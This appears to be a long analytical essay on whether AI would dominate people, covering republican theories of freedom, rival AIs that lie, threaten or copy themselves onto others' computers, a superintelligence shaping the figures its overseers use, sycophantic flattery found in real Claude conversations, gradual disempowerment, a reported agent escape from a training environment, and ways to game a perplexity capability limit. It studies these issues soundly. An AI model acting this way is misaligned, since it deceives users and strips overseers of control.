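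Kolodny himself objects to subordination, which means ranking as somebody's inferior. In his theory, only individual human beings can subordinate one another, and the stronger party can end it by refusing to use or endorse their power. By that standard, the town's AI couldn't subordinate anyone, though the councillors behind it could. Pettit thinks goodwill is too weak a remedy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning, whereas Pettit would change the law.

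Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that people would still be pets, however kind their owners were. An AI that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. It could ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers, but to be free they would also need a way to stop it if its reasons failed to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but Sparrow notes that most writers on superintelligence expect it to be able to defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

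Much of the argument depends on that expectation. An AI could be far cleverer than the climbers and still have no control over the gate, just as a chess champion has no power over the people he beats. But cleverness does bring some kinds of power. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, and an AI can do either through conversation alone.

### An AI that could never want to interfere

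Sparrow thinks the residents would be unfree even if designers could guarantee that the AI would never want to interfere, because it could still interfere if it wanted to. He admits that this case stretches the theory to its limits. Such an AI might seem to lack power in the relevant sense, since a master is threatening only if his wishes might change.

He accepts that people would keep their freedom if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and he isn't sure that something so limited would count as an agent, or as truly intelligent. He also warns that an AI with permanently fixed motives would have a fixed idea of people's interests, which might come to differ from their own idea of them.

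Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disputes the point about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Sparrow's last worry is harder to dismiss, especially for an AI with a fixed objective. The climbers may not need to fear its whims, but they would have no say in what it permanently counted as interference. If the council could retrain it, as supporters of corrigibility want, its motives would no longer be beyond anyone's control, and the climbers would depend on the council's will.

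An AI that could only apply fixed rules would be more like Yudkowsky's gravity than like a master. An avalanche can kill a climber, but it doesn't dominate anyone, because it has no will. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) makes a similar case for automating parts of government. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a good deal of discretion, and the people he stops are at the mercy of his judgement. Nobody would need to flatter an automated system that applied a published standard, because it would have no moods.

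Sparks and Jayaram add that automation helps only under certain conditions. If a bank's customers can neither influence its formula for granting loans nor challenge the result, the formula just carries out the bankers' will. The argument also works better for traffic cameras than for the town's AI. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. An AI that stops the tobacco deliveries when its leaflets fail, and works on the smoker's mind when that fails too, fits this description.

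### Enough freedom

Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but questions whether this would be so bad. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. People who would like God to exist have to reject one of its premises.

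Luck uses two imaginary futures to reject the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. In both, humanity has become rich and corrupt through technology and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. In one future the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving a good enough agent able to step in when that is right.

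Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have power over their children, though no more than good care requires. Luck uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, and doesn't claim that adults are like children.

The example of the aliens is about preventing people from harming others, so it offers little support for an AI that might take away the smoker's tobacco. Pettit wouldn't count wiping out other civilisations as a basic liberty, since people can't all exercise it together. A law against it would therefore leave the freedom he cares about intact. But in Luck's story, humanity as a whole has gone wrong and would vote down any law or other check on itself. The harm this would do to the aliens is a real drawback of giving humans the final say.

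But an unchecked AI would be an improvement only if it stepped in for the right reasons, and the people under its power couldn't independently make sure that it did. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

### Power that people can check

Pettit doesn't think people have to be able to block everything a stronger party does. The state is far stronger than any citizen, and he divides its power over citizens into three kinds: the power to keep people from leaving, to treat some worse than others, and to impose whatever general laws it likes. A constitutional right to leave deals with the first. Clear, stable laws that apply to everyone deal with the second, if independent courts enforce them.

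Such laws do nothing about the third. The town's AI could ban mountaineering in one short sentence, apply the ban to everybody and never change it. Yudkowsky's stable rules would protect the residents from case-by-case meddling but not from whoever chooses the rules. To keep rule-makers in check, Pettit relies on elections and on people's ability to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. He considers the system good enough if those who lose out have good reason to think it was just tough luck rather than the result of somebody's hostility or indifference.

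Some critics object that a public strong enough to control the state could itself dominate any individual. Pettit answers by distinguishing agents that make plans for whatever situation arises from those that can only carry out ready-made plans for a few. Voters have a ready-made way to remove a government but none for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

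The distinction suggests a design for the town. Pettit's example of a team with ready-made plans is a group of lifeguards who know what to do if a swimmer gets a cramp or a current carries one out to sea. The council could give its AI a similar list of plans and publish it. One plan might be to close the mountain track when the avalanche risk passes a stated level. Climbers could look up the level, dispute the measurement and campaign for a different rule. If the track closed, they could see that it would have closed for anyone. But the list would have to be narrow, because, as Pettit notes, lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim would dominate everyone on the beach.

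In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that such checks would survive a very large gap in ability. A central bank's staff know more about money than most politicians do, but politicians can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and change the bank's mandate. They might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasons, judge its results or tell when to overrule it, and a formal right to overrule it would then be of little use.

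Rost argues that checks that normally back one another up could also fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's work. People can tolerate a central bank that explains itself badly as long as they can still assess its record. A superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether its record was good, and it could shape the figures people used to judge it. Rost thinks better institutions can't solve this, because Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

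### Not building it

Sparrow concludes that if people couldn't check a superintelligence, they should reconsider research that might lead to one. Luck offers an analogy: most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to land safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone's release, they would stay at home whatever the odds. By Sparrow's argument, even a friendly superintelligence would be like the hijacking.

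Some people might accept the hijacking if the alternative was worse. Sparrow concedes that there could be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become an AI's pet, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. A resident with an incurable disease might think a cure was spectacular enough, while a healthy climber might not. If the council built the AI, it would make that choice for both of them, perhaps permanently.

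The argument is not a reason to avoid an AI whose power people can still check. Rost sets the limit at the point where overseers can no longer judge an AI's work well enough for the usual checks to function. By that standard, the council could still use an AI to read scans at the clinic, if doctors can test its diagnoses and patients can go elsewhere. The council would find it much harder to justify a single AI that ran the clinic, the shops and the road to the mountain.

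## Whether the room lasts under competition and growing reliance

Suppose the council gets the AI it wants, one that leaves the smoker and the climbers alone and lets people check its work. The next town then builds an AI whose only goal is to control as much of the region as possible a hundred years from now. Unlike the council's AI, it will lie, steal or threaten whenever that helps. It may take away the residents' room to pursue their own goals even if the council's AI never changes. The residents could also lose that room without any rival AI, by handing over one decision after another to an AI that does what they ask.

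### What restraint costs a competitor

Byrnes believes a capable AI can care about norms as well as outcomes, but thinks such an AI may be at a disadvantage. If one agent cares only about the distant future and another also cares about following norms, then, other things being equal, the distant future will look more like what the first one wants. The first agent can keep its promises while a good reputation is useful, and break them when it expects to get away with it. Byrnes calls this an important dynamic but isn't sure how decisive it will be.

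A small advantage in growth can matter a great deal if it lasts. Suppose the two AIs start with equal resources, and the ruthless one's grow by 10% a year while the restrained one's grow by 8%. The restrained AI has 29% of the total after 50 years and 2.5% after 200. Its resources still grow 47-fold in the first 50 years, so the residents may become much richer while losing much of their influence over the region. They keep what they have only as long as the ruthless AI judges that taking it isn't worth the resources required.

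People often benefit from keeping to norms. Carlsmith points out that secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go to conflict, and that free and tolerant societies attract people who want to live and work in them. He thinks this attraction helps explain why so many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. But these benefits mostly arise between agents of roughly comparable power. An AI that could easily take a town's reservoir would gain little by trading for the water. Carlsmith still doesn't dismiss the benefits, because he thinks there may be crucial stages when humans and AIs are close enough in power to need each other.

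Byrnes gives several reasons why trust might work less well among AIs than among people. Few people can seem sincere for years and then betray their allies, and those who would are mostly too impulsive to wait, but an AI could be patient. An AI also doesn't have to win over allies as a person does, because it can copy itself, or break into other AIs' computers and run its copies there. It may also be easier to build a weapon that ignores boundaries than to build a defence against it.

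AIs might get around this by reading each other's code, but Byrnes doesn't see how an AI could prove that the code it shares is the code it runs. Carl Shulman suggests that the two AIs instead openly build a third one from scratch, designed to carry out their deal, and take turns handing their resources over to it in small amounts. If each has 100 units and hands over one at a time, neither can lose more than one unit by going first. The third AI could also check each side's claims by inspecting its secrets, without revealing them to the other side.

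The arrangement depends on each side knowing roughly what the other owns, since an AI that had hidden half its resources could hand over the rest and still have enough to break the deal. It also protects only the interests the parties bargain for. The two AIs could agree to divide the region and never fight, but the climbers would be no better off unless one of the AIs had negotiated on their behalf.

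### Policing rivals

An AI that is concerned only with its own conduct will do nothing to stop a rival from taking control of the region through deception and threats. If the council tells its AI to protect the residents from rivals, the AI has to find out what other people's AIs are doing and stop some of them. It also has to stay stronger than those AIs, which gives even a peaceful AI a reason to gather resources.

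How much the council's AI has to interfere depends on how quickly a rival could do serious harm. If the neighbour's AI would need months to buy up the mountain, the council's AI can wait for the first illegal purchase and go to court. But if a rival could release something that no defence would stop, acting after the first violation would be too late. The council's AI would have to inspect everybody with enough computers to build such a rival, and most of those people would have done nothing wrong. The proposed night-watchman AI would intrude in this way, since it would stop or audit the training of rival superintelligences, though it would leave ordinary life alone. A climber who wanted to be free of domination would then depend on an AI that could shut down any data centre in the world.

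Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, gives a reason not to hand control to AIs with different values, even peaceful ones. Our descendants might study moral philosophy for millions of years and learn which view is right, but control only a small part of the universe because their ancestors gave away the rest. People can always share power later, but they may be unable to get back power they have given away, so Wei Dai would have them keep it until the moral questions are settled.

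Carlsmith agrees that this matters, but replies that the programmers of a powerful AI could use the same argument to justify keeping all the power from the rest of humanity. They could say that they would share it if their own reflection told them to. Another commenter asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to find the right answer. The reply was that humans have a record of progress in philosophy and AIs had no comparable one, though this difference could disappear.

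Keeping options open for a million years also means that somebody has to stop everyone else from claiming the unused land. Wei Dai's argument therefore requires the same policing as before, for much longer, and it assumes that whoever holds the power stays willing to give it up. The case for waiting is strongest for decisions that nobody could reverse, such as handing over distant galaxies, and much weaker for giving an AI a modest share of resources that people could later tax or buy back.

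### Giving people what they ask for

An AI with no rivals could still leave people with less room by trying to please them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that doing what a person intends is not a safe target for an AI, because the person's intentions depend partly on what the AI has already shown and recommended. It is very hard to work out how an action will affect everything somebody might later want, and people with simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy. So an AI that seeks people's approval will tend to simplify what they want, even if it has no plan to gain power. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

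They illustrated the argument with toy simulations, which predate today's assistants and contained no language model. In the first, a human chose at random 10,000 times among four options, each worth 1 point on average. An AI watched the results and kept a running estimate of each option's value, moving it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. The last row of the table shows how often the AI rated each option best, averaged over ten runs.

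| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward | 100% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Size of the reward | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| AI rates it best | 23% | 28% | 31% | 18% |

An unbiased AI would have rated each option best 25% of the time. The differences come from luck and the way the AI learns. When the fourth option pays out, the AI's estimate jumps by about 10 points and takes roughly twenty more tries to fall back to 1, but for most of the run it is close to zero.

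In the second simulation, the human's tastes drifted at random, changing the value of each of the four options. Without an AI, the human kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option it thought the human valued most, and assumed that its influence made that option slightly more valuable to the human. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random changes. Over 10,000 choices, the human came to choose one option almost every time, and earned more reward than without the AI. An AI that knew only the human's original tastes also narrowed the choices, but less.

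Such a small nudge can have a large effect because it always pushes in the same direction. If random pushes of size 1 are equally likely to go up or down, 10,000 of them typically leave a value about 100 away from where it started. Over the same 10,000 steps, nudges of 1/200 in one direction add up to 50. After 40,000 steps, both figures are about 200, and beyond that the nudges have the larger effect.

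Mitelut and colleagues chose the size of the nudge, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real recommendations change people's tastes. The simulated human still had access to all four options but had stopped wanting three of them. An assistant that planned the residents' weekends could similarly lead the climbers to lose interest in climbing while the track stayed open, if each suggestion of a pleasant walk made the next climb slightly less appealing.

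Mitelut and colleagues want AIs to score the effect on people's future goals separately from the task. One of their formulas is

$$K' = \sum_i U_i\, f(g_i)$$

where $f(g_i)$ is the value of goal $i$ after the AI acts. $U_i$ is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and otherwise a number $\zeta$ that makes losses count for more. Suppose somebody has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 9 and cut the other to 2. A plain sum rises from 10 to 11, so the AI would approve. With $\zeta$ at 0.4, the sum is 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 9.8, and it would refuse.

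The formula fails when a goal disappears. If a lost goal is worth 0, it adds 0 to the sum whatever $\zeta$ is, so an action that raised the first goal to 11 and destroyed the second would pass. Making $\zeta$ strongly negative doesn't help. If $\zeta$ were −10, a goal that fell from 5 to 2 would add −20, and the AI could improve the score by destroying what was left of it. A penalty based on how much value each goal had lost would avoid this.

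### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a privacy-preserving method. They found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some conversations, Claude flattered users who believed that others were persecuting them or that they had a grand destiny. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people outside the conversation, or wrote complete personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

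Even at the low rate of one in a thousand, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such cases daily. Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for disempowerment had become more common over time, and that users rated these conversations more highly. The ratings are more worrying, because a developer that trained its models on users' approval would reward this behaviour. This fits the argument that an AI can reduce people's control by pleasing them. However, the study measured what a conversation might lead to, and a person who sends one scripted message may still run their own life well.

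*HumanAgencyBench* tested AI assistants in 2025, using language models to play the users and grade the answers. Across six kinds of behaviour, the assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions didn't consistently do better. So developers probably can't rely on general progress to produce assistants that protect people's control, though newer models may score differently.

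### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole society could permanently lose its room through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any AI plotting to take over and without a sudden jump in ability. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought to function. Somebody can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

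If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge will tend to lose to companies that don't. An employer can copy a trained AI and run it day and night without paying it a minimum wage. Once people expect an occupation to disappear, fewer train for it, so employers need AI even sooner. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. These companies can also spend their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to vote for a change of course.

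Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which the next table illustrates with invented figures for the town.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town's total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents' income | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Residents' share | 60% | 12% | 6% |
| Cost of residents' food, housing and energy | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Left for everything else | 30 | 90 | −30 |

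In the middle column, the residents have three times as much to spend as they do today, but they direct only a small part of what the town does. In the last column, AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy until the residents can't afford to live there, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

Each AI in this scenario could have a modest task, respect everyone's boundaries and shut down when told to. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AIs do what their designers intend is not enough to prevent this outcome, and they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

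Their argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because institutions need people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many states treat them generously, partly because they vote and have working relatives who care about them. That suggests political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. It is less clear that those rights would survive if nobody's labour were needed, since the pensioners' relatives would lose their bargaining power too.

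*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out important mechanisms, and notes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold. If disempowerment damaged the schools, courts and power grids that AI companies depend on, or provoked strikes and riots, it might slow the technology causing it. Such an interruption could give people time to change course, though they might have to live through a good deal of damage first.

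### Help that doesn't save the colony

One response is to keep AI to tasks that people understand and can take back. If the AI were vastly more intelligent than people, this might leave them exposed to dangers they don't understand. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines humans who exist to serve ants and who do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. The humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters with great satisfaction. They have never studied disease, so when one arrives, they carry on building bridges while the colonies collapse. Other versions of the scenario give the humans more freedom.

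| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study freely, but only do the usual tasks | They identify a deadly fungus, and many colonies collapse |
| Study freely, but only give the ants information | The ants can't understand infection and are helpless |
| Study freely, and do anything the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
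| Do whatever satisfies their urge to kill anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They protect the ants, and fill other planets with laboratories to do so |

In the first three rows, the humans hardly interfere with the ants, but the colony dies and can no longer pursue any goals. The fourth row shows why the ants might have wanted strict limits. Conitzer notes that even in the last row, which may look like a success, the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, if that had needed only slightly different anthills. In a further version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different creatures.

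Unlike the ants, the town's council could understand what an antifungal drug does even if it could never have invented one. Conitzer suspects that many researchers have this smaller gap between people and AI in mind when they propose that AIs should only answer questions or copy human behaviour. If the gap stays that small, people can approve unfamiliar kinds of help without having to choose between a useless helper and an uncontrollable one. The size of the gap therefore matters as much as the AI's goals, and the leading AI companies have recently begun to discuss limiting it.

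### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states the company's core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control.

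A shared limit is meant to let AI companies be cautious without falling behind their competitors. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an AI agent had escaped from its training environment, and that the company said the pause had set it back against its competitors. If every company had to stop at the same point, a pause wouldn't give the lead to a less careful rival. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't set the first limit, or explain who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls it a fancy way of proposing no limits.

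OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th word of a test text with $N$ words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

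Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but describes three drawbacks. The first is that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

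The second drawback of a perplexity limit is that companies could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one word in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each such word a probability of one in $10^{30}$ instead of one in ten. Its perplexity would be about 7% higher, but it would lose almost no useful ability. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development.

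Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. That could leave the residents worse off, with an AI that knew less about the world but pursued its goals more ruthlessly. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

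Somebody would still have to enforce any of these measures, so the policing problem returns, but it is milder because only a few companies train the most capable models. Inspectors could watch those companies without watching everyone who owns a computer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed laws along these lines. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they would place evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Enforcement would become harder if training a dangerous model became cheap enough for thousands of organisations.

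Such a limit could keep AIs weak enough for people to check and bargain with, but it would do much less to stop people from relying on them more. An AI well below the limit could still replace the town's clerks, drivers and nurses, and the council would have just as much reason to use it.
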